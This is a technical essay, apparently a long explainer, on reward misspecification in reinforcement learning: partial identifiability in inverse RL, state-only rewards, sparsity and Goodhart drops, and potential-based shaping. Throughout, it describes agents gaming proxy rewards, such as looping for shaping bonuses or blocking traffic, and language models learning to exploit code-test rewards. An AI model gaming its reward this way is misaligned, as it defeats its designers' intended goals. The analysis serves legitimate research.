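Suppose the robot has an old broom that works half the time. One reward gives 1 for sweeping a dirty floor, whether or not the floor ends up clean. Another gives 10 if the floor ends up clean and −8 if it stays dirty. Both average 1 per sweep, so if they are otherwise identical, every policy has the same expected return under both. The projected angle between them is zero, and an agent trained on one cannot exploit it at the expense of the other.

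Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a change of this kind *S′-redistribution*. A reward R₂ is an S′-redistribution of R₁ if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s,a,S′)] = E[R₂(s,a,S′)]

where S′ is the random next state and the average uses the environment's transition probabilities. If a transition is impossible, its reward does not enter the average and can be anything at all.

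The two rewards have equal averages only while the broom's chance of working stays the same. With a new broom that works 90 percent of the time, the first reward still averages 1 per sweep, but the second averages 8.2. With a worn-out broom that works 10 percent of the time, the averages are 1 and −6.2. If waiting earns nothing, a robot trained on the first reward keeps sweeping with the worn-out broom, while one trained on the second stops. If the second reward is the true one, the first robot is reward hacking, because it earns 1 per sweep while the true reward averages −6.2. The proxy is hackable with this broom even though it was unhackable with the original one.

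### What demonstrations leave open

A designer who writes a next-state reward by hand decides what each outcome is worth, but an algorithm that learns the reward from data may be unable to determine this. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the algorithm infers a reward function that would explain an expert's observed behaviour. But the expert only needs to know the average reward of each action to choose between them, so its choices don't show how much each good or bad outcome contributes to that average.

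Skalse and colleagues prove this in terms of the *Q-function*, Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Knowing the Q-function exactly determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution, and anything calculated from it leaves at least the same ambiguity. This applies to the standard models of an expert, in which the expert either always takes the best action or takes better actions more often.

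Comparisons between pieces of behaviour are more informative. If a person sees one sweep that worked and one that failed, and says how much better the first was, their answer reveals the difference between 10 and −8. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, if people make mistakes at a known rate that depends on how close the two stretches are in value. The comparisons don't determine the reward of impossible transitions. A reward learned this way could therefore carry over to a worse broom, but if no broom in the training environment could scratch the floor, the learned reward for a scratched floor might have any value.

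For demonstrations, the ambiguity is about as bad as it could be. Suppose the chance that the broom works changes from 0.5 to 0.51, and consider a reward of x for a clean floor and y for a dirty one. To fit the demonstrations, x and y must average 1 at the old probability. Suppose we also want them to average −1 at the new one:

0.5x + 0.5y = 1
0.51x + 0.49y = −1

The solution is x = −99 and y = 101. This reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but after a change of one percentage point it makes sweeping worse than doing nothing. Any target other than −1 would also have worked.

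Theorem 4.2 of the 2023 paper generalizes this result to any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target values L(s,a). For every state and action where the two sets differ, some single S′-redistribution of the true reward under the first set averages exactly L(s,a) under the second. Where the two sets agree, the average reward is unchanged. The proof solves the same pair of equations for each state and action where the probabilities differ. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

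*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how this can affect behaviour. Suppose a reward is learned from data that does not distinguish between rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. If the transition probabilities then change at all, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one (Theorem 52). Theorem 53 measures how wrong the learned reward can be, using a distance that, like the projected angle, depends only on how two rewards order policies. The distance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the rewards order policies in opposite ways. In the new environment, every set of rewards that fit the same data has a diameter of 1. This holds even if the probabilities changed in only one state, because the learned reward can be large enough in that state to outweigh everything else.

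Skalse and Abate show that every true reward has a counterpart that fits the same data but leads to very different behavior after the change, so the problem is not limited to peculiar rewards. Using an algorithm that favors simple rewards is not a general remedy, because whichever reward it selects, the true one could be another that fits the same data.

But the size of the rewards matters more than the theorems suggest. In the broom example, a change of one percentage point reversed the robot's behaviour only with rewards of about 100. If every reward had to lie between −10 and 10, the average at the new probability would stay between 0.82 and 1.18, and the robot would keep sweeping. A small change in the environment may therefore do little harm when rewards are bounded.

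A larger change in the environment's dynamics can do harm even when the rewards are small, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. An agent moves around a slippery grid, where choosing right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another could give −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

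### Narrowing the form of the reward

A learning algorithm that can produce only rewards of the form R(s,a) or R(s) cannot redistribute reward across next states, because these rewards don't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that the Q-function determines the reward completely under this restriction. Skalse and Abate add that their Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply, provided the true reward also has the restricted form.

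The restriction removes less ambiguity for demonstrations than for the Q-function. Adding a potential-based term changes the reward without changing what the expert does, and the average of such a term over the next states,

γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

is a function of the state and action alone. An algorithm limited to R(s,a) can therefore still learn a reward that contains it, and the average inside it uses the probabilities of the training environment. Cao and colleagues count what remains open. With 16 states and 4 actions, R(s,a) has 64 entries. An expert that chooses at random, favouring better actions, reveals at most 48 independent numbers, because its four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves 16 free values, one for each state, which is exactly enough for an arbitrary potential.

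When a designer is describing a task, the choice between these forms usually makes little difference. The designer can turn any reward on transitions into a state reward by adding *auxiliary states* that record what has just happened. In the cleaning example, the new states would include "clean, having just been dirty and swept", and a reward for that state replaces the reward for the transition. If each new state consists of the last state, the last action and the present state, two floor states and four actions give at most 16 new states. The robot collects each reward one step later, which multiplies every return by γ but doesn't change the ordering of policies. The exploits also remain, so a designer cannot make a reward safer just by rewriting it as a state reward.

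When an algorithm learns a reward from an expert, choosing what the reward can depend on means making an assumption about the expert. Skalse and colleagues point out that the data may contain nothing about the auxiliary states. If the algorithm observes only whether the floor is clean, and can learn only R(s), then its designers have assumed that the expert cares about nothing else. If the expert is also careful with the toys, this assumption is false, and the algorithm can represent that care only as a preference about floors.

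Requiring a learned reward to be sparse is another possible restriction, and it removes a different part of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate observe that two reward functions that each reward only a single transition cannot differ by potential-based shaping. They can still differ by S′-redistribution. With the broom that works half the time, a reward of 2 for sweeping the floor clean averages 1, and so does a reward of 2 for sweeping and leaving it dirty. Both are as sparse as a reward can be without being zero everywhere, and they cannot be told apart from an expert's choices. With a perfect broom, the first averages 2 and the second 0. With a useless broom, the first averages 0 and the second 2, so a robot with the second reward would do best to choose the useless broom.

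### Learning rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of how a learned action reward fails. From a starting state, an agent can take action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B, and it returns to the start from either. Visits to A are good and visits to B are bad, so an expert always takes a. An algorithm could learn to reward A and penalise B, or it could learn a reward of 1 for taking a and −1 for taking b, and the expert's behaviour would fit both. If the two actions then swap their effects, an agent with the action reward keeps taking a and so keeps visiting B. A reward that depends only on the state cannot fail this way, because it does not reward the actions themselves.

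They call a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under any transition probabilities. They prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a disentangled reward must also depend only on the state. They also give a condition under which an algorithm restricted to state rewards finds the true reward, up to a constant. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and the condition requires that chains of these links connect all the states.

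This condition also limits what auxiliary states can do. If every state records the last transition, a state that records a move out of the kitchen can only follow a state in which the agent was in the kitchen. That earlier state cannot also lead to a state that records a move out of the bedroom, so no chain of links connects the two groups. Rewriting a next-state reward as a state reward therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

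The algorithm of Fu and colleagues alternates between two steps. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and then trains the agent to be harder to distinguish. Inside the classifier is a score of the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term with h is potential-based and can absorb whatever the demonstrations leave ambiguous. After training, the researchers keep g as the learned reward and discard h.

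In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When the researchers changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on this recovered reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on a learned R(s,a) did only slightly better than chance. In a maze where a wall moved between training and testing, the learned R(s,a) rewarded the agent for taking the old route, which the wall now blocked. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the state-only version.

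The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers learned a reward from its normal running, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained it again. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl forwards. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. Copying the expert's policy directly scored −58.8. An older method scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action reward, so making the reward depend only on state was not enough by itself.

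Other methods make the same restriction, including *f-IRL* (2020), which reuses the two theorems. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) recommends state rewards for predicting what an expert would do under different dynamics. Later work has questioned how far the theory supports this.

Cao and colleagues object that the condition on links between states does not specify the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings it is too weak. If there is only one action and it can lead from any state to any other, all the states are linked, but watching an expert reveals nothing about the reward because the expert has no choices. They also require either that transitions are deterministic or that each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as there are states that can follow it. With that addition, the condition on links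 is both necessary and sufficient.

Their analysis also lets researchers test the assumption that reward depends only on the state. In the environment with 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward must satisfy 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so most possible behaviours fit no state-only reward. If the expert's behaviour is one of these, the assumption is wrong.

Observing the expert in a second environment is an alternative to restricting the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine R(s,a) up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that two experts who differ only in their discount factor identify a reward under the same condition as one expert whose reward ignores actions. But Cao and colleagues' result for two environments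 assumes that R(s,a) is the same in both, and it need not be if the reward depends on the next state. In the broom example, the reward of 10 or −8 averages 1 with the old broom and 8.2 with the new one. An algorithm could work out the 10 and the −8 from those two averages, but only if it allowed the reward to depend on the outcome.

Poor results in practice have prompted another line of criticism. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that when the agent is trained with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that reuses old experience, the learned reward still depends on the training dynamics, even when the true reward depends only on the state. With proximal policy optimisation, another common algorithm, which learns from the current policy's behaviour, the learned reward can be free of that dependence if the environment meets the conditions.

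Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the training algorithm. They replace the condition on links with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that transfer should usually be possible in principle. This seems too optimistic, because P describes only how the expert's states follow one another. An environment where every action has the same effect can satisfy the condition, even though the expert's choices there reveal nothing about its reward. Their practical suggestion is to learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation and then train on it with soft actor-critic. It does not depend on the rank argument, and they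 report that it improved transfer considerably.

The last objection is that true rewards often depend on actions. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, the state-only version of the algorithm by Fu and colleagues scored 891.9, while the version with an unrestricted reward scored 1839.8. The state-only version lost much less on their three other tasks. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the state-only assumption too strict and let the reward depend on actions. Their algorithm compresses the state and the action separately, removing as much information as possible about the next state, and learns a reward from what is left. They also average over classifiers from different stages of training, because the final classifier was trained mostly on competent behaviour and may give misleading rewards to an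 agent that has just started learning. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, agents trained on these rewards earned higher true returns than agents trained with earlier adversarial methods.

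## Does sparsity change how often Goodhart drops occur?

Sparsity cannot make a proxy safe by itself, but sparse proxies might fail less often, or less badly, than dense ones. Karwowski and colleagues varied the sparsity of the rewards in their simulations and found that it correlated weakly with the size of Goodhart drops. Sparser rewards probably had smaller drops, but they did not compare a sparse proxy with a dense one for the same task.

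### The simulated problems

The simulations used four kinds of small decision problem.

| Environment | What the agent faces | Sizes | Reward types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | A square grid where the agent can move in four directions or wait, and where two opposite corners end the run | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 | Terminal, Path |
| Cliff | A grid with a cliff along the bottom row, where any move next to the cliff has a 50 percent chance of ending in a fall | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 | Cliff |
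| RandomMDP | Random transition probabilities and two terminal states | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions | Terminal |
| TreeMDP | A branching tree where half of the tips end the run and the other half lead back to the root | Depth 2 to 9, 2 actions | Terminal |

All the rewards are next-state rewards. *Terminal* rewards give a random amount between 0 and 1 for reaching a terminal state and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for reaching any other state. *Cliff* rewards work the same way, except that there is only one goal and the penalty for a fall can be as large as 5. For *Path* rewards, the researchers drew a random route between the two corners of the grid. Squares on the route carry no penalty, squares off it carry a random penalty, and the end of the route gives a positive reward.

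For each problem, the researchers drew two reward functions of the same type, R₀ and R₁, and set a random fraction σ of the values in each to zero. They treated R₀ as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing the two:

Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward. Two unrelated reward functions with many entries are usually nearly perpendicular, so the ten proxies covered a wide range of angles. The researchers repeated this for five values of σ from 0.1 to 0.9 and four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99.

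They controlled the optimisation pressure in two ways, both using a number α. In one method, the agent maximises its proxy return plus α times the *entropy* of its choices, which measures how random they are. In the other, the agent works out Q\*(s,a), the Q-function of the best policy for its proxy, and then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/α). As α increases, either agent's behaviour goes from almost optimal for its proxy to almost random. They expressed the pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1, and tested 27 values between 0.01 and 0.99. The two methods gave similar results.

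### Measuring the drop

To compare drops across problems, the researchers rescaled every return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The *normalised drop height* is then

NDH = max over λ of J_true(π_λ) − J_true(π₁)

where π_λ is the policy at optimisation pressure λ. It gives the difference between the best true return at any pressure and the true return at full pressure. In the three-action example, where the worst and best true returns are already 0 and 1, the true return peaks at 0.54 and ends at 0.30, so the drop height is 0.24.

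The formula can also be positive when the true return falls from the beginning. In that example, when only action A had a reward, the true return fell steadily from 0.43 to 0.30, which gives a drop height of 0.13. Such cases should have had little effect on the results, because they are rare when the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees, as it would have been for most of the mixtures.

The drop height was above zero in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The cases overlap a good deal, because they come from 1,520 combinations of environment, discount factor and sparsity, each tested with ten proxies and two optimisation methods. The 19.3 percent includes every drop, however small. The heights of these drops roughly followed an exponential distribution, with many small drops and a few large ones.

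The 19.3 percent figure does not estimate the chance that a designer's proxy will fail. A commenter on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues called choosing reward functions uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption", because random rewards with many entries are nearly perpendicular by default. A designer's mistakes are less likely to be random. For instance, the score in CoastRunners was not a mixture of the intended reward and noise.

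### What predicts a larger drop

The main experiment varied several settings at once, which made their effects hard to separate. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran further simulations that changed one setting at a time. They used RandomMDP with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions, 1 to 4 terminal states and a discount factor of 0.9, except when one of these was the setting being studied.

The table gives the correlation r between each setting and the drop height. Squaring r gives the share of variation in drop height that a straight-line fit to that setting accounts for.

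| Setting | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| Sparsity | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Determinism of the environment | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | Not significant |

The angle between the rewards accounts for about ten times as much variation as sparsity does, but leaves more than 90 percent unexplained. Proxies closer to the true reward tended to reach their peak true return at a higher optimisation pressure (r = −0.34 between distance and peak position). Both results fit the geometric account of why drops occur.

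The researchers reported the sparsity correlation under a plot but did not discuss it in their list of findings. Its p-value is below 10⁻¹⁹, which would require about 10,000 data points at this correlation. The researchers give a sample size of 1,000, so they probably counted ten proxies for each of 1,000 problems as separate observations. These observations are not independent, because proxies for the same problem share a true reward and an environment. With only 1,000 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.004. The sparsity correlation would still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correlation for the number of actions would not.

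Sparsity accounts for little of the variation in drop height, but its average effect may not be small in relative terms. The fitted drop height falls by about three quarters, from 0.0094 at a sparsity of 0 to 0.0024 at a sparsity of 1, although the absolute reduction is 0.7 percent of the difference between the worst and best policies. The correlation is weak because drops vary so much, and most cases may have no drop. Knowing a reward's sparsity would therefore help very little in predicting its drop on a particular task.

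### Which way the correlation points

The paper uses σ inconsistently. In the main text, it is the fraction of values set to zero, so a higher σ means a sparser reward. But the appendix gives σ = 1 as the standard setting for the single-setting experiments. By the main text's definition, every reward in those experiments would be zero, and no drop could occur.

Since drops did occur, σ = 1 there probably means that the researchers kept every value. If the sparsity plot also uses σ for the fraction kept, its negative slope means that rewards with more zeros had larger drops, not smaller ones.

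The other experiments offer a rough check on which end of the sparsity line represents a full reward, meaning one with no values set to zero. If they used full rewards, their average drops should match that end. The fitted drop is 0.0095 in the discount-factor experiment at the standard γ of 0.9, and 0.0077 in the experiment on the number of actions with nine actions, the middle of the standard range. Both are close to the 0.0094 at the zero end of the sparsity line and well above the 0.0024 at the other end. So a sparsity of 0 probably means a full reward, and the sparser rewards probably had smaller drops.

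This is not conclusive. The first experiment on the number of states gives a fitted drop of about 0.027. That is also well above 0.0024, but it is nearly three times the figure from the discount-factor experiment, which should have had much the same standard settings. A straight line may also fit poorly at its ends. The direction of the correlation is uncertain until someone checks it against the code.

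### What the sparsity result can support

Even if sparser rewards did have smaller drops, a designer could not conclude from these simulations that a sparse proxy would reduce the drop for a given task. The designer's true reward is fixed by the task, but the simulations changed the true reward along with the proxy, so they compared sparse tasks that have sparse proxies with dense tasks that have dense ones.

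In fact, the proxies may have been denser than the true rewards. Take a small problem with four states where half the values are zero:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R₀ | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Other reward R₁ | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Proxy, an equal mixture | −0.15 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The true reward has two zeros and the proxy has one, because a mixture of two rewards is zero only where both are zero, barring an exact cancellation. If the researchers chose the zeros separately for R₀ and R₁, only about a quarter of the proxy's values would be zero at a σ of 0.5. If they chose the same positions for both, the proxy would have exactly as many zeros as the true reward. Neither procedure produces a sparse proxy for a dense true reward, such as a pass-or-fail test for software that also has to be readable.

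These sparse rewards also differ from typical ones, such as +1 for winning at chess, which give the agent nothing until it succeeds. Terminal rewards penalise ordinary states, so setting a value to zero usually removes a penalty. In Gridworld, the agent can then wait forever on an unpenalised square, which may be better than crossing several penalised squares to reach a corner. The procedure can also remove the reward for success. At σ = 0.9, each terminal state keeps its reward only 10 percent of the time, so a problem with two terminal states loses both rewards about 81 percent of the time, leaving scattered penalties and no goal.

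Very sparse rewards can also reduce the average drop by leaving the agent with nothing to optimise. With eight states and 95 percent of the values set to zero, every value in the proxy may be zero. The agent's true return then stays the same at every pressure, so the drop height is zero. A small drop height means only that the agent lost little from its peak, which may itself have been low. The drop height is zero both for an agent that learns nothing useful and for one that learns the task perfectly.

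Setting reward values to zero may also change the angle between the true reward and the proxy. The angle predicts drops more strongly than sparsity does, so some of the correlation between sparsity and drops could come from changes in angle. Correlating drops with one setting at a time cannot separate the two effects.

The largest difference from ordinary training is that these agents never had to find their rewards. They used *value iteration*, a planning method that starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly recalculates every value from the known rewards and transition probabilities until the values hardly change. In the environment with a thousand rooms, such a planner would identify the correct setting of the first dial immediately.

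Rewards are also easy to reach in RandomMDP, because its transition probabilities are drawn at random and almost every action has some chance of leading to any state. Even a learning agent would soon visit the few states with rewards. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of more zeros in the reward function, not the effect of rewards that the agent encounters rarely or late. If sparse rewards limit hacking mainly because they make exploits hard to find, these simulations could not have detected that effect.

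### A study that favours dense rewards

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. According to their abstract, they analyzed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments and found that reward density significantly affected how often agents hacked their rewards. The paper reports that dense rewards reduced the frequency of hacking by 18.7 percent compared with sparse ones.

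That result comes from a separate experiment with 600 training runs, not from the 15,247 episodes. The researchers tested two levels each of reward density, alignment with the true objective, and complexity. They ran each of the eight combinations in five environments, with 15 random seeds per environment. Good alignment reduced hacking by 31.2 percent, more than density did, and complex rewards increased it by 9.4 percent. Rewards that were both dense and well aligned reduced hacking by a further 7.6 percent.

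In principle, this design suits the question better than the simulations on small decision problems. It varies density and alignment separately, and because its algorithms learn from experience, the difficulty of exploration can affect the outcome. But the paper never defines "dense" or "sparse" or describes the rewards. A dense reward might have been a potential-based version of the sparse one, or it might have contained extra information about the true objective. In the second case, the experiment would show that a more informative proxy is safer, which few people would dispute. It is also unclear which five environments the experiment used, because the paper calls them custom environments but earlier lists only three.

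Another problem is that the paper doesn't explain whether human experts or the researchers' six automatic detectors labelled the 600 runs for hacking. If the detectors did, some of the difference between sparse and dense rewards could be an artefact. One detector flags unusual reward patterns, including jumps of more than three standard deviations. Suppose an agent gets nothing for 99 steps and then 1 for finishing the task. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so the final reward is a jump of about ten standard deviations, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Another detector checks whether the proxy and true rewards are correlated over windows of 50 steps, which they can't be if the proxy is zero throughout a window.

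The reported effect size and p-value for complexity also seem inconsistent. The paper gives an effect of 0.67 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.003, but with 600 independent runs divided equally between simple and complex rewards, an effect of that size would have a p-value far below one in a billion. The discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, such as grouping runs from the same environment in the analysis, but the paper doesn't describe one.

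In January 2026, the researchers revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new abstract mentions neither reward density nor the 15,247 episodes. It describes a different detection method, which changes superficial features of an agent's behaviour and checks whether the score changes too, yet it reports the same precision and recall as the original abstract, 78.4 and 81.7 percent. The omission does not retract the density result, but the researchers no longer present it as a main finding, and the original evidence was too poorly described to be relied on much. It would be unwise to cite the 18.7 percent figure as an established advantage of dense rewards.

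### Proxies that people designed

In the earlier paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built proxies with mistakes that a designer might plausibly make. The proxies were for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and a video game. According to Karwowski and colleagues, most of them led to reward hacking. That is a much higher rate than the 19.3 percent in Karwowski and colleagues' own simulations, but the two figures measure different things.

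Pan and colleagues divided the mistakes into three types. A *misweighting* mistake gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing sudden braking too little. An *ontological* mistake replaces the intended quantity with one that seems to capture the same idea, such as average traffic speed instead of journey times. A *scope* mistake measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, for example by monitoring only the traffic near a junction.

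None of these types corresponds to sparsity. A pass-or-fail reward for software can have a mistake of scope if the tests cover too few inputs, and so can a reward given at every step. In the traffic simulation, average speed gives the agent frequent feedback, but the agent can still raise the average by keeping some cars on the on-ramp so that the others move freely. Measuring average speed more often would not measure how long the waiting cars take to reach their destinations.

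Pan and colleagues also varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing neural network size or training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the change was sudden. In the traffic simulation, agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, but beyond a certain network size the agent began to block the on-ramp, and the true reward fell sharply. The researchers called such changes *phase transitions*. They make it hard to judge a proxy from early results, because the proxy and true rewards may rise together until the behaviour changes.

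Average drop height also depends on the ability of the agents tested, which limits what can be learned from it about sparsity. If the best policy for a proxy is harmful but beyond the agents' ability, the measured drop will be zero whether the reward is sparse or dense. A more capable agent might discover the harmful policy under the same reward. Karwowski and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating near-optimal policies directly, which is practical only in small environments.

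The timing of hacking is less predictable when agents have to learn. *SimHack* (2026) describes 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems, under 33 combinations of training settings. The onset of detectable hacking depended on the training settings and chance as well as the model's tendency to hack before training, so that tendency alone was not enough to predict it. A simulator that took these factors into account predicted the onset with a median error of 11.3 percent. Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, and it was worse when easy problems were presented before hard ones.

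The effect of additional attempts suggests that hacking depends partly on whether the model finds the exploit. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding an exploit in each attempt, a batch of eight attempts at a problem will contain it about 0.8 percent of the time, and a batch of 64 about 6 percent. Once the exploit earns a higher reward than the other attempts, training can reinforce it. Two rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore lead to hacking at very different times, depending on how easily the model finds the exploit and how clearly the reward distinguishes it from honest attempts.

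## Rewards for intermediate steps

Because sparse rewards are hard to learn from, designers often use *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. In a well-known early example of how this can go wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and rode back without penalty. The boat in CoastRunners collected rewards from reappearing targets in much the same way.

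A small example shows that circling can be the best policy for such a reward. Suppose place B is one step closer to the goal than place A, and moving from B to the goal earns 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going from A to B to the goal has a return of 0.9, and going back and forth between A and B for ever has a return of 0. The designer now adds a reward of 1 for every move from A to B, and nothing for moving back. The endless loop earns

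1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

while going to the goal earns only 1.9.

The designer could increase the reward at the goal to make reaching it worth more than the loop. The goal reward would have to be more than about 4.7 here, and more than about 50 if γ were 0.99, because an endless loop is worth more when future rewards are discounted less. Without discounting, no goal reward is large enough. In Klassen's version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then give a total reward of 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough can collect more than any fixed goal reward.

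### Shaping that cancels out

The bicycle could profit from circling because it earned a reward for approaching the goal and never had to pay it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the agent has to pay back. Their answer is potential-based shaping. With a potential Φ that is, for example, higher closer to the goal, the designer adds

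F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. They proved that the optimal policies stay the same, whatever the potential and whatever the environment's transition probabilities.

To see why, write out the discounted shaping rewards for the first three steps of a run:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential of s₁ appears with a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, and the same happens to s₂ one line later. The sum telescopes, so that after T steps only two terms remain:

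γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can make the term zero by giving terminal states a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), regardless of what the agent did.

As Klassen notes, the value of every action in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), under any policy, so an almost optimal policy also stays almost optimal.

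In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −0.9 after discounting by one step, so the total reward for the loop is 0.

| Behaviour, starting at A | Goal reward only | With 1 added for each approach | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B, then to the goal | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
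| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that potential-based shaping does not always make the reward for a loop zero, although the theorem is often described that way. If Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0, each loop from A earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in shaping rewards, and looping forever earns 1. Going to the goal also earns 1 in shaping rewards, so the agent gains nothing by looping instead.

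Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma stresses that this only rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, though people sometimes take it to mean that all other shaping is unsafe. If a one-way door stopped the agent from returning to A, for instance, the agent could collect the reward for moving to B only once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. These include S′-redistribution, which is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same.

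### When the terms do not cancel

The guarantee depends on γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the state where a run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term reverses the optimal policy. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the run with a reward of either 0 or 100. Suppose the designer gives the worthless ending a potential of 1,000 and the good ending a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent earns 1000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the good one. At γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the worthless ending, as it would for any γ above about 0.1.

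Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but found that this does not solve the problem. If the state just before the worthless ending has a high potential, the agent receives a large reward for reaching that state and never loses it. Giving the ending a potential of zero solves the problem. The last step then adds −Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of the state before the ending, and this cancels the rewards the agent received as the potential rose.

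Runs can also end at a time limit. Grześ treats the state in which this happens as the end of that run, so its potential must be zero there, although the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. If the potential isn't set to zero when time runs out, and it is high enough near the goal, the agent can earn more reward by waiting there until the time limit than by finishing.

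In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) instead keep the usual potential when time runs out, because the task has not reached a terminal state. Their runs last up to 324 steps and γ is 0.99, so discounting shrinks the leftover potential to about 4 percent of its full value. With a limit of 20 steps, about 82 percent would remain, and the agent could have good reason to wait near the goal.

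The shaping rewards also have to use the agent's own discount factor, γ. If the designer leaves out γ and sets the reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a step back loses exactly what a step forward earns. But the step back comes later, so an agent that discounts the future gives it less weight. In the example with A and B, let Φ(B) be 10. Each loop then earns 10 − 9 = 1 and endless looping earns about 5.3, while going to the goal earns 1.9, so the bicycle problem returns.

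The potential can change during training as long as the amount added on arriving in a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it. This is hard to ensure in training methods that store past steps and reuse them. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the algorithm recalculates the arrival potential of an old step but keeps the old departure potential.

### Two dense rewards for the same goal

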